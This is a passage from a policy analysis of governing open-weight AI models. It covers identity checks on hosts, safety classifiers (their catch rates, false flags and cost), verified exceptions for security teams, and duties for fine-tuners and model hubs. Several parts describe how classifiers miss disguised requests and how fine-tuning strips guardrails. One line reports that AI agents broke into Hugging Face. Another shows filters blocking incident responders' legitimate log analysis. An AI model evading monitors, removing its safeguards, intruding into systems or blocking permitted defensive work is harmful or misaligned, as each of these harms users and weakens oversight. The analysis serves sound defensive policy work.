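Identity checks cost the most, relative to revenue, for small customers. If a document check costs $2, it takes 40% of the revenue from someone who spends $5 and 0.2% from someone who spends $1,000. Exempting small accounts would leave a gap, because a person looking for help with a weapon may need only a few dollars' worth of answers. Limiting the checks to the most capable models is better, because a student trying out a small model then faces no check, and the cost falls on a part of the market with larger customers.

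Storage is a minor expense. A host that handles ten million exchanges a day, at 10 kilobytes each, would need 9 terabytes to keep them all for 90 days. Human review is far more expensive. If a filter flags one exchange in a thousand, the host has 10,000 to review every day. At three minutes each, that is 500 hours of work a day, which would require more than 60 full-time reviewers. No small provider could do that. It could instead review only accounts with repeated flags or a single very serious one, and signatories could share the cost of a review team.

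Identity checks for computing will also let stolen and shared accounts through, a drawback that is harder to measure. Ansari points out that these checks grew out of proposals about training, where a few large customers book long jobs. Inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. Providers can manage a check when a customer opens an account, but they can't repeat it for every request.

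### The privacy objection

People often choose open-weight models because they don't want the developer to read their data. If the host read it instead, that would defeat the purpose. Monitoring also exposes more than the older proposals did, since a record of what a company's employees asked reveals much more than a record that the company trained a model. A host that collects prompts and copies of passports also becomes a target for thieves.

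The draft answers part of this. Most exchanges would pass through an automatic check that no person sees, and the host could discard their text. For verified customers, even flagged text could be left out of the records. Someone who accepts neither could still run the model on their own hardware. That option suits a hospital with its own servers but is of little use to a journalist who needs a very large model and has only a laptop. The agreement could let trusted organisations, such as press-freedom groups, vouch for people who have good reason not to show a host their identity documents.

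Just Security objects to know-your-customer rules for open models, arguing that export controls would force developers to check everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy open access and do little about misuse at home. The duties here avoid both problems because they don't cover downloads and they apply to domestic and foreign customers. However, a determined person could still download the weights and run them unmonitored. Even Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which calls on governments to drop ineffective export controls, describes the firms that provide access to models as "often best positioned" to deal with such threats.

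The loss of privacy would be hardest to justify if governments used the records for other purposes. The agreement should limit what hosts look for to the listed harms, and forbid them from sharing records with anyone else unless the law requires it. Although a signatory can't promise to ignore a court order, it can promise to tell the customer about one where the law allows, and to delete the records on time so that there is less to hand over.

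## Requiring safety classifiers as a condition of hosting

A host can't read millions of prompts and answers, so a duty to check them for listed harms in practice requires a safety classifier. Without one, the model's own training may offer little protection. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 15 plainly harmful biology prompts. Three open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, refused no more than 1.3% of the time. Every refusal from Anthropic's models came from content filtering on the service, which downloaded weights don't include.

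### How a classifier works

A host can run a classifier on both the customer's prompt and the model's answer. The first check either passes the prompt to the model or blocks it, and the second screens the answer before the customer sees it. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes this sequence for Model Armor, a filtering service that Google sells for use with models on any cloud.

Checking the request first means the host doesn't have to generate an answer to a prohibited one, but a harmless-looking question can produce a dangerous answer. Checking the answer can catch this, but it works poorly with chat services that display text as the model writes it. The host must either hold the answer back until the classifier has read all of it, or check it in pieces and cut it off partway, after the customer has already seen some of it.

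Most open classifiers are small language models that a developer has trained further on prompts and answers labelled safe or unsafe. *TRACE* (2026) lists the main ones:

| Classifier | Developer | Parameters | Training examples | Host can add its own harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 8 billion | Not listed | No |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | Not listed | No |
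| ShieldGemma | Google | 2 billion | 10,500 | No |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6 to 8 billion | 1.19 million | No |
| NemotronGuard | Nvidia | 8 billion | 514,617 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 billion | Not listed | Yes |

The last column matters if an agreement has its own list of harms. A host using Llama Guard gets Meta's categories, while a host using gpt-oss-safeguard can write the agreement's definitions into the classifier's instructions.

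A classifier typically gives each text a score, and the host acts on texts that score above a threshold it chooses. Suppose a question about how long anthrax survives in soil scores 0.4 out of 1. A threshold of 0.3 would block a vet who asked it, while a threshold of 0.8 would let through an attacker who asked the same thing. Google offers three settings for Model Armor and warns that the most sensitive one is likely to block a lot of harmless content.

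Adjusting a classifier's threshold doesn't fully adapt it to different rules. *FlexGuard* (2026) tested classifiers on prompts under strict and loose definitions of harm, and Qwen3Guard's score fell by 19.2% between the two. A host that adopts an agreement's definitions therefore has to retest its classifier, even if it did well under the old definitions.

### What the large clouds filter by default

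The three hyperscalers all sell filters, but they differ in whether a customer who does nothing gets one with another developer's model.

| Service | Filter on by default for other developers' models | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, models sold by Azure | Yes | Customers with Microsoft's approval |
| Microsoft, pay-per-use models in the older portal | Yes | Any customer |
| Microsoft, Managed Compute | None announced | The customer decides whether to add one |
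| Amazon Bedrock | Only for child-abuse images | The customer decides whether to add a broader filter |
| Google Cloud | No general content filter | The customer decides whether to add one |

Microsoft has the strongest default, a standard guardrail on every model sold by Azure except audio models. The older rule, in Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, lets any customer switch the filter off during or after deployment. But Microsoft offers thousands of open models from Hugging Face through a separate service, which it introduced in June in *Announcing Foundry Managed Compute* (2026). The announcement covers identity, networking and access controls but doesn't mention a content filter, so customers probably have to add their own.

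Guardrails are optional on Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, according to AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration*. Since April 2026, a customer has been able to impose one guardrail on all its accounts (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026), but the customer still decides what it blocks.

Amazon also looks for abuse itself. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it checks images for apparent child sexual abuse material and may block the request. Its other monitoring treats open and closed models differently. Amazon keeps flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days, and all traffic from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. It exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, probably because the supplier of a closed model can make monitoring a condition of supply. AWS says it "may" run automatic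 classifiers on any third-party or fine-tuned model, but it does not commit to doing so.

Google's built-in filtering for models on its Vertex service covered only its own Gemini models in March 2026, according to Google Cloud, and customers using other models had to connect Model Armor themselves. Google's documentation is less clear about Meta's models. In August 2025, Google Cloud's *Fully-managed Llama models* told customers that its Llama 4 service didn't use Llama Guard. A Chinese-language version of the instructions, Google Cloud's *要求 Llama 預測*, still described Llama Guard as on by default in January 2026. By December, Google Cloud's *Request Llama predictions* had no setting for it. The translation may have been out of date, but a customer could still easily have believed that a filter was in place when it wasn't.

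A default filter may also cover the wrong harms. Microsoft's four content categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Weapons come under violence, but none of the four clearly covers help with breaking into computers. A host could leave this filter on for every customer and still miss one of the harms an agreement on capable models would most likely list.

### Accuracy, delay and cost

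Most published figures on classifier performance come from companies or researchers with a classifier of their own to promote. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is an exception. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including dedicated classifiers and general models, such as GPT-5.4, prompted to act as classifiers. The best systems of both kinds caught 93–96% of harmful content and had similarly low false-positive rates, but dedicated classifiers were about five times faster.

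Those results are probably near the upper end of what a host would see, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content. Other tests found much lower catch rates, at least for older classifiers. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. That test included hostile statements without slurs, such as a call to keep disabled children out of public schools. Some people will also disguise their requests to get past a classifier, so real catch rates will be lower than those in tests with plain requests.

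A catch rate can also overstate what a classifier adds, because the model may already refuse the requests that are easiest to catch. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested this with two open-weight models. In one set of requests to Qwen3-32B, Llama Guard 3's catch rate was 3.4 times as high for requests the model refused as for those it answered. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the two rates were about equal. A model with its guardrails removed refuses almost nothing, so this overlap matters less and the same classifier adds more.

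False-flag rates vary even more. *Poly-Guard* (2025) used harmless requests written around the EU's AI Act and found that Amazon's filter flagged 28% of them and Microsoft's 0.2%. Microsoft's low rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because its categories barely cover the subjects in that test and a filter that flagged nothing would score 0%. *PGuard* (2026) is more useful because it includes real harmless traffic. Its own classifiers stopped between 3.69% and 5.05% of text requests on average, and two versions of Qwen3Guard stopped more.

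Delay is a smaller problem. *RealGuard* (2026), which presents a rival classifier, timed Llama Guard 3 at 29 milliseconds, Llama Guard 4 at 62 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard at 54. Few people would notice these delays in a chat, but they add up in automated work, where one task may involve hundreds of requests, and pressure to save time can lead a host to choose a worse classifier. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that keeps commercial AI agents to their assigned tasks and must respond within 100 milliseconds. One small model answered in 81 milliseconds but approved only 49–67% of legitimate requests. The developers preferred a model that took 95 milliseconds and approved 99–100%.

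Running a classifier is also fairly cheap. Suppose an Nvidia H100 processor performs one check every 62 milliseconds, and the host pays $7.91 an hour for it, Microsoft's price on Managed Compute. Checking both the prompt and the answer for 10 million requests would take 344 processor-hours and cost about $2,700, or 27 cents per thousand requests. A host that ran several checks at once on each processor would pay less. Using a large general model as the classifier could cost far more. When Waibl and colleagues tested systems for detecting disguised requests, closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much.

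### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false flags when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a host handles 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, a far smaller share than the classifiers in *PGuard* stopped. Each day it would flag 950 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones.

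| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 49,995 | 9,949,005 | 9,999,000 |

Of the 50,945 flags the host gets, 950 (1.9%) are correct. At a false-flag rate of 4%, which is closer to the *PGuard* results, the host would get about 400,000 false flags a day, and one flag in 420 would be correct.

The general rule is:

*correct flags ÷ false flags = (harmful requests ÷ harmless requests) × (catch rate ÷ false-flag rate)*

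In this example, the catch rate is 190 times the false-flag rate, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which applies this arithmetic to predictions of violent crime, shows that when 1% of cases are positive, a tool needs a catch rate 99 times its false-flag rate for half its flags to be correct. The host would need a ratio of 9,999, so with the same catch rate it could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,500.

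Even a classifier that caught all 1,000 harmful requests would raise the share of correct flags only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Cutting false flags would raise that share much more, and so would checking only the traffic where harm is more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends the second approach for detecting fraud, with checks at high-value moments such as a large bank transfer. A host could similarly reserve its strictest checks for the most capable models. If one request in 1,000 to those models were harmful, 16% of flags would be correct.

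Nobody outside the hosts knows what share of requests is harmful, and it surely differs between a coding service and a chatbot with no guardrails. A drafter should try several estimates of that share before deciding what should happen when a classifier flags a request.

### From one flag to a decision

Blocking is the mildest response. In the example, one harmless request in 200 fails, so someone who sends 20 requests a day is wrongly blocked about every ten days. Most people could tolerate that, particularly if the host told them what had happened. But an AI agent that sends 300 requests to finish a coding job has a 78% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, if false flags fall at random. Customers whose agents are wrongly blocked have a reason to look for a host without a filter.

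A second check can remove many of the false flags. The host runs the fast classifier on every request, then sends the flagged ones to a slower, more accurate model. If the second model confirms 90% of the flagged harmful requests and only 2% of the flagged harmless ones, the host blocks 855 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. Nearly half its blocks are then correct, but it misses another 95 harmful requests. The real gain would probably be smaller, because models often misclassify the same requests.

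Having people review every flag would be impractical. At three minutes per flag, a host would need more than 300 full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly three hours to find each harmful request. Closing an account or calling the police after one automatic flag would be worse, because the host would be wrong about 98% of the time.

Reviewing accounts works much better than reviewing single requests. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 500,000 accounts that send 20 each, and the 1,000 harmful requests come from 100 of those accounts. If the host reviews any account with three or more flags in a day, it would catch nearly all of the 100 harmful accounts, along with about 67 harmless ones flagged by chance alone. Reviewers would examine about 167 accounts, 60% of which would be misusing the model.

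This calculation assumes that people who send harmful requests send several, and that false flags are random. If 1,000 people each sent one harmful request, a threshold of three flags in a day would catch almost none of them, so the host would still need to act on single requests for the most serious harms. False flags also cluster, since a biologist or a security analyst may trigger the classifier all day with ordinary work. Model Armor doesn't track conversation history, so a host that uses it would have to build the account score itself.

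### The blocked breach logs

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, commercial providers' safeguards blocked the security team's attempts to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with their models, because the log was full of real attack commands and code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) concludes that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It doesn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

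The team switched to Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. With AI doing much of the analysis, the team finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Because the model ran in-house, the attacker's data, and the stolen passwords and keys in the log, never left the company.

Defenders of open weights can fairly cite this case, but GLM-5.2 helped because Hugging Face controlled the whole system. A mandatory classifier on a hosted copy might well have blocked the same log. Account scoring wouldn't have helped either, since a customer who submits thousands of attack commands looks like a serious abuser. A hospital under attack may not have the hardware or staff to run a large model itself, and would then have to rely on a hosted copy.

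Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, agreed in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that this is a sensible backup. She thought the underlying problem was that incident responders had no verified way to get past the safeguards.

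Verified access would let a host make exceptions for security teams. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, proposes in *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* that a provider receive proof that the logs came from the customer's own systems and that an authorised security team is analysing them. The provider could then relax its safeguards for that work alone. OpenMined is promoting its own method of supplying the proof, but a host could start with something simpler. It will already have verified the identity of anyone using its most capable models, so it could let security teams register in advance and name the staff who may ask for an exception.

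Teams have to register in advance because attacks move quickly. The intruders at Hugging Face spread through several internal systems over one weekend, when a host's approval desk might be closed. The exception should cover only computer security, so that the checks for biological weapons and child abuse stay in place, and it should expire after a few days unless the team renews it.

Checking prompts and answers separately also lets the host make a narrower exception for defenders. The host can allow prompts that contain attack code but keep checking answers for new attack tools. That would suit most log analysis, because the dangerous material is in the prompt and the defender wants an explanation. Some defenders also need a working attack to test whether a repair holds, and the host could ask them for stronger proof.

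An account with relaxed safeguards would be valuable to a criminal, and attackers often steal credentials, as they did from Hugging Face. The host should therefore require a physical security key or something equally hard to steal, and keep monitoring the account. A dishonest customer could also present attack code as a log from its own network. Requiring proof of the log's origin would make this harder, except for a criminal with a registered company and a real network. Even with verified access available, a team that refuses to send stolen passwords to an outside company would still need its own model.

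### Setting a performance level

An agreement that required Llama Guard, or a cloud's filter at its "medium" setting, would date quickly. The "medium" setting also means different things on different clouds. Microsoft's refers to how severe the content is, while Google's refers to how confident the filter is. Microsoft's guide also appears to have its labels reversed, calling the setting that flags the most content the "least restrictive".

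Filters also change without their names changing. In January 2026, Google upgraded one of Model Armor's filters in Mumbai and Singapore to make it more accurate, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. A test from before the upgrade would no longer describe the filter in those regions. The agreement should therefore specify results:

> When a customer uses a model that reaches the capability level, the host must check prompts and answers for the listed harms. Customers may make this check stricter but may not turn it off, except through verified access for defenders. An independent evaluator must test the check as it runs on the host's servers. The check must block at least 90% of clear requests for each listed harm and no more than 0.5% of harmless requests. The evaluator must use at least 500 harmful requests for each harm and 10,000 harmless ones, including ordinary work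 in medicine, biology and computer security, and must keep the requests secret. The host must publish the results, along with how often the model still gave a harmful answer, and must repeat the test every year and after any change to the classifier, its settings or the model. The host must not close an account or report a customer because of a single automatic flag.

The 90% figure is a little below what the best systems achieved in the test by Waibl and colleagues. The 0.5% figure is harder to meet, judging by how the classifiers in *PGuard* performed on real traffic. A host is more likely to meet it by checking only for the listed harms and confirming flags with a second model. Before fixing either number, the agreement's sponsors should confirm that at least one freely available system can meet both at once. If none can, they should relax the 0.5% limit first for the gravest harms, where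 wrongly blocking a request does much less harm than missing a dangerous one.

The test needs 10,000 harmless requests because a few hundred are too few to measure a low error rate reliably. Waibl and colleagues used 300 harmless prompts for content checks, which is enough to compare systems broadly. But a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, twice the limit, would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a mistake. Over 10,000 requests it would make about 100 mistakes, and the evaluator would see that it had failed.

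Collecting 10,000 realistic harmless requests raises a privacy problem, since the best source is customers' own requests. Signatories could ask some customers to contribute requests, then remove personal details before sharing them with the evaluator. A small host could avoid most of the expense by adopting a system that another signatory has already put through the test. The evaluator would then need to confirm only that the host was running the same classifier, with the same settings, on the same model.

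## Setting duties for fine-tuners and reaching the anonymous ones

A host can filter what a derivative model produces, but only the fine-tuner knows what went into the model and why. An agreement could use that knowledge by giving fine-tuners their own duties. However, fine-tuners range from multinational companies to people who give only a username, and most of them do nothing dangerous.

### Whom to regulate

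*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways to deal with risky modifications. A government can put duties on the people who modify models, require the original developers to guard against modifications, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability.

Putting duties on modifiers lets a regulator act against the person who made a model more dangerous. Without such duties, a developer barred from training on certain data could also set up a subsidiary to fine-tune on it. But the duties would cover a very large group. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to 18,000 by the end of that year, though not all of them will have modified a model. The burden would be greatest for small companies, which may also know too little about the original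 model to judge what their changes have done.

Requiring the original developer to act keeps the number of regulated companies small. The developer of a closed model can screen customers who want to fine-tune it and limit the changes they make. Williams and colleagues accept that many such measures are impractical for open models. Before releasing an open model, the developer can still test how it behaves after likely modifications. The developer can also warn fine-tuners which changes would be dangerous.

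Relying on liability law requires no new rules, but a victim would have to prove that the fine-tuner was careless and that this caused the harm. The fine-tuner has most of the evidence. Voluntary guidance is quick to write and lets governments try out a duty before making it law, but it mainly helps fine-tuners who already want to behave well.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and having any rules for original developers also cover modifications. They would wait for evidence of harm from modified models before regulating fine-tuners directly, and in 2025 they found few verified cases. The evidence now looks stronger for image models, because many of the models depicting real people that users moved from Civitai to Hugging Face were add-ons trained to depict one person.

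If governments do regulate fine-tuners, Williams and colleagues suggest imposing duties only on those who meet two conditions. The original model must already be regulated, and the fine-tuner must either knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards or have some other reason to think the modification could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer. Those who meet both conditions would have to register with an authority and show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had contained it.

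Under this test, a bank that fine-tunes a capable model on customer-service transcripts has no duties. Someone who publishes the same model with its guardrails removed has duties, and so does a biology company that leaves the guardrails alone but makes the model much better at work with dangerous viruses.

The test is a good starting point for an agreement because it targets the changes that matter. Its weakness is the word "knowingly", since a fine-tuner who weakens the safeguards by accident may never check, and so would not be covered. The agreement's sponsors could fix much of this by supplying a short set of harmful requests for fine-tuners to run before and after training, which would show them whether the safeguards had weakened.

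### Passing restrictions down the chain

A releaser can try to bind fine-tuners without a regulator by putting a flow-down clause in its licence. Suppose the licence bans use for cyberattacks and requires anyone who shares a modified version to attach the same ban. Ana fine-tunes the model and publishes her version with the ban attached. If Ben compresses Ana's version and shares the result, he has to attach the ban too. The OpenRAIL family of licences works this way, with a list of banned uses that carries over to derivatives.

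If Ben leaves the ban out, the people who download his version may never learn of it. The releaser could sue Ben, but its claim against his users is less certain. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Licences for open software rest on copyright, which applies whether or not the user agrees to anything, but model weights may not qualify for copyright because no human wrote them. The releaser would then have to rely on contract, which normally requires agreement, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

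Many releasers also choose licences that are incompatible with a ban. Apache 2.0, the most common licence for open-weight models, gives everyone broad rights to use and modify the work and sets out all the conditions for passing it on. A separate policy that bans some uses conflicts with those rights. Alibaba has published such a policy for its Qwen models, most of which it releases under Apache 2.0.

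Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 85.0% stated a licence, but only 21.2% referred to a policy on acceptable use. The 21.2% leaves out Qwen, whose descriptions and licences don't mention Alibaba's policy. Including Qwen would raise it to about 40%. Most of the hub's popular models would therefore have no use restrictions to pass on, even if every fine-tuner copied the terms.

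They propose a revised Apache licence with the use policy attached. This would remove the contradiction, but a releaser would still have to discover a breach and pay to enforce the licence.

Use restrictions can also disqualify a model from an exemption in Europe. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), models with a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the AI Act's documentation duties, but a licence that bans particular uses doesn't qualify. Releasers can verify users' identities and keep the exemption, provided they don't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country. A releaser might therefore prefer gating to a flow-down clause. Models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk get no exemption, so their releasers can add restrictions without losing one.

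### How quickly restrictions disappear

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to use restrictions as people build on each other's models. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They used tags, descriptions and names to reconstruct 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it.

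A program then searched the licences for use restrictions by looking for phrases such as "must not" near mentions of harms such as malware or surveillance. The team checked it against 200 licences labelled by a person and a language model. The program found 91% of the restricted licences, and 96% of the licences it marked as restricted were in fact restricted.

The team started from 1,916 restricted models with no recorded parent and traced their descendants for up to ten steps, each a single fine-tuning, merge, compression or similar change. This gave them 133,812 descendants and two separate measures.

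The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. If it fell at exactly that rate from the start, 59% of descendants would show a restriction after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

The auditable share is the proportion of descendants whose terms, strict or permissive, can be determined from public records. It was 38% after one step, rose above half at times between steps two and four, then fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven.

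A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If Ana's licence clearly bans cyberattacks but one of the models she merged has no licence, her model has a visible restriction but isn't auditable. If Ben wrongly replaces an OpenRAIL licence with a permissive one, his model has no visible restriction. It can still be auditable, because complete records would reveal the contradiction. A high auditable share therefore doesn't mean people are obeying the restrictions.

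Neither measure shows that a legal duty has ended. A restriction may still bind someone who can't find it, though enforcing it would be harder and less fair. The audit also covers only one hub at one point in time and excludes repositories with restricted access.

Software packages lose less of this information. Among packages descended from ones with a strict licence, the team found that average licence strictness fell sharply over two steps but then roughly levelled off. A program normally lists the packages it depends on in a machine-readable file, whereas a fine-tuned model has its parent's abilities but may contain no record of it.

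The team also simulated three policies that a hub could apply to models with no clear licence. A model could inherit the strictest terms among its ancestors, inherit terms only if its ancestors' terms matched, or be required to have declared terms, with a restriction as the default if no ancestor had stated terms. The table shows the average number of steps before the auditable share fell to 20% or less, which was seven without any policy.

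| Share of unclear models the hub acts on | Inherit strictest terms | Inherit if ancestors agree | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 19.8 |
| 100% | Over 30 | Over 30 | Over 30 |

The results at 75% varied widely between runs. Inheritance does little at lower rates because many models have no ancestor with clear terms to inherit. A declaration supplies those terms. But the simulation assumes that every declaration settles a model's terms, whereas real uploaders will make mistakes and some will lie. It would also be odd for a hub to label a model as restricted when nobody had restricted it.

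A hub can avoid that oddity by asking for facts and leaving unknown terms marked as unknown:

> Anyone who publishes a derivative model on a signatory hub must name the models it came from, describe the changes, and include every use restriction they know applies. The hub must not publish the model until the uploader has provided this information.

The uploader makes this promise directly to the hub, so the hub can enforce it even if someone further up the chain left out the terms. Asking the owners of two million existing models to make it at once would be impractical, so the hub could start with the few thousand models that account for half of all downloads.

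### Europe's one-third test

Someone who significantly changes a general-purpose model can become its "provider" under the AI Act and take on legal duties. As a guide, the European Commission considers a change significant if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, the same fraction Microsoft uses in its framework. A hub doesn't become the provider just because someone uploads a model to it.

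A standard estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token of training data. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

*original training = 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations*

*threshold = one third of that = 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations*

*fine-tuning on 100 million tokens = 6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations*

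The fine-tuning is below the threshold by a factor of 50,000. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so the test in effect compares amounts of data. This fine-tuner would need to train on five trillion tokens to become a provider.

The Commission chose a relative threshold so that people who modify small models and large ones get equal treatment. Fine-tuners who can't find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model use a fixed threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²² operations for a model that isn't classed as posing systemic risk. In the example, the fine-tuner would reach it with about 79 billion tokens. Not knowing the original's compute therefore lowers the threshold 63-fold, but it is still about 800 times the compute used in the example.

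This threshold, like Microsoft's, misses the removal of a model's safeguards, because people can do that cheaply. It also misses many improvements in ability. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques for improving models after training, most of which raised test scores more than training with five times the compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

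The European Commission could argue that removing the guardrails from a model with systemic risk significantly changes that risk, however little compute it took. Its guidelines call the one-third compute threshold only "indicative". But its *General FAQ* says that fine-tuners become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed that threshold, so fine-tuners have little reason to expect this argument. Neither document is binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final word.

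Even fine-tuners who cross the threshold mostly face paperwork. They must document their changes and the data they added, and have a copyright policy for that data. They must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new model's risks, but only if the original model posed systemic risk.

Few people on Hugging Face seem to be thinking about these duties. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched the descriptions of more than 4.2 million models, datasets and demos and found 1,394 that mentioned the Act. Of those, 1,129 included a claim of compliance or a statement of who was responsible, and some passed the responsibility to users. These results suggest that an agreement can't count on fine-tuners to work out their own duties from a law. They aren't evidence of widespread violations, since most fine-tuners are far below the threshold.

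### Choosing what triggers a duty

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have divided responsibility differently. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Fine-tuners of such a model would have become responsible as developers only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the fine-tuned model from causing catastrophic harm.

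For a model just large enough for the bill to cover, California's compute threshold for fine-tuning was almost the same as Europe's one-third threshold. But when the fine-tuning was cheap, the California bill still gave somebody a duty. For an open-weight model, that was the releaser, who couldn't see the derivative or withdraw it and so could have complied only by acting before publication or deciding not to publish. Newsom objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

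An agreement could instead depend on what a model can do. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a related proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort modifications by kind. Minor adjustments made by fine-tuning would be insubstantial, while larger ones and jailbreaking (getting around a model's restrictions) would be substantial. The paper also notes that the EU rules remain ambiguous on when a modifier becomes a provider.

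Most individuals cannot test for dangerous capabilities, but an agreement could spare them the need by presuming that a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's abilities. Signatories would publish a list of models that reach the capability level at which clouds assess their own models, and a fine-tuner would only have to check whether the parent was on it. The list would miss a smaller model that someone had made much more capable, so fine-tuners should also have duties if they know that their version does far better than its parent at dangerous tasks.

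Another option is to base duties on the size of a derivative's audience. A hub can count downloads without running any tests, and a student whose model attracts 20 people would have no duties. But the duty would begin only after thousands of people had the file. It would also be easy to avoid. If it began at 10,000 downloads, someone could upload ten copies under different accounts and collect 9,000 downloads for each without triggering it. Some harms also need only a small audience. The deepfake models mentioned earlier averaged about 430 downloads each.

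A model's capability should therefore trigger the duties that prevent harm, and these should apply before publication. Audience size is a better trigger for duties that are worthwhile only when many people rely on a model, such as keeping its documentation up to date.

For some harms, a system's purpose is enough to justify a duty, and neither trigger is needed. The EU's ban on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images applies to anyone who puts a system on the market for that purpose, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The ban has no compute threshold. A fine-tuner who publishes only weights might argue that weights aren't a "system", so an agreement should name models too.

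### Companies, named publishers and anonymous accounts

The same duty will affect a company with lawyers very differently from a person who can abandon their account, so an agreement should group fine-tuners by how it can reach them.

| Fine-tuner | What makes a duty enforceable | Suitable duties |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Law, contracts with releasers and hosts, and its own signature | Test safeguards, keep records, report incidents, fix or withdraw a faulty model |
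| Named publisher | The hub's terms and the publisher's reputation | Declare the parent and changes, run a short test, answer reports |
| Anonymous account | The hub's power to refuse or limit publication | Declare the parent and changes; verify identity privately for derivatives of the most capable models |

Companies can carry the most demanding duties because regulators can find and fine them, and their customers may insist on evidence of safety. Many also run their models through a cloud provider, whose contract can require them to test a derivative before offering it to the public. A company that fine-tunes a model only for its own staff poses less risk to outsiders, so an agreement could leave it with only the duties its host already imposes.

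Named publishers include academics, volunteers and small groups that convert or improve models. They can lose an account that took years to build, which gives them a reason to follow a hub's rules. But many work for free, and long reports would drive some of them away. Declaring a model's parent takes a few minutes, and the short test described earlier would add little work if the hub ran it. The publisher of a model with more than 10,000 downloads a month, counting identical copies together, should also keep the description current and respond to fault reports within 14 days.

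Fines and lawsuits don't work against anonymous accounts because nobody knows whom to pursue. Regulators' informal methods don't work either, because they depend on the account holder answering messages. The EU's AI Office, for example, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

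Other users aren't a reliable substitute for a regulator. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions on Hugging Face that alleged a breach of the AI Act. One user started ten of them, and other people reported that user as spam in three of the ten.

This leaves the hub, which controls the one thing an anonymous fine-tuner wants from it, an audience. It can set a condition before the model becomes public:

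> Before publishing a derivative of a model on the capability list, the hub must verify the uploader's identity. It must not reveal that identity to other users and must delete the identity records one year after the uploader removes the model. The uploader must state whether they knowingly weakened the model's safeguards. Every signatory hub may suspend an uploader who makes a false statement.

The uploader could still publish under a pseudonym, and anonymous accounts could still share derivatives of smaller models. Most hobbyists would never have to show an identity document. Someone who builds on the most capable models would have to trust the hub with their real name, which could be dangerous for a researcher whose government disapproves of the work. A university or civil-liberties group could vouch for such people, as press-freedom groups could for a host's customers.

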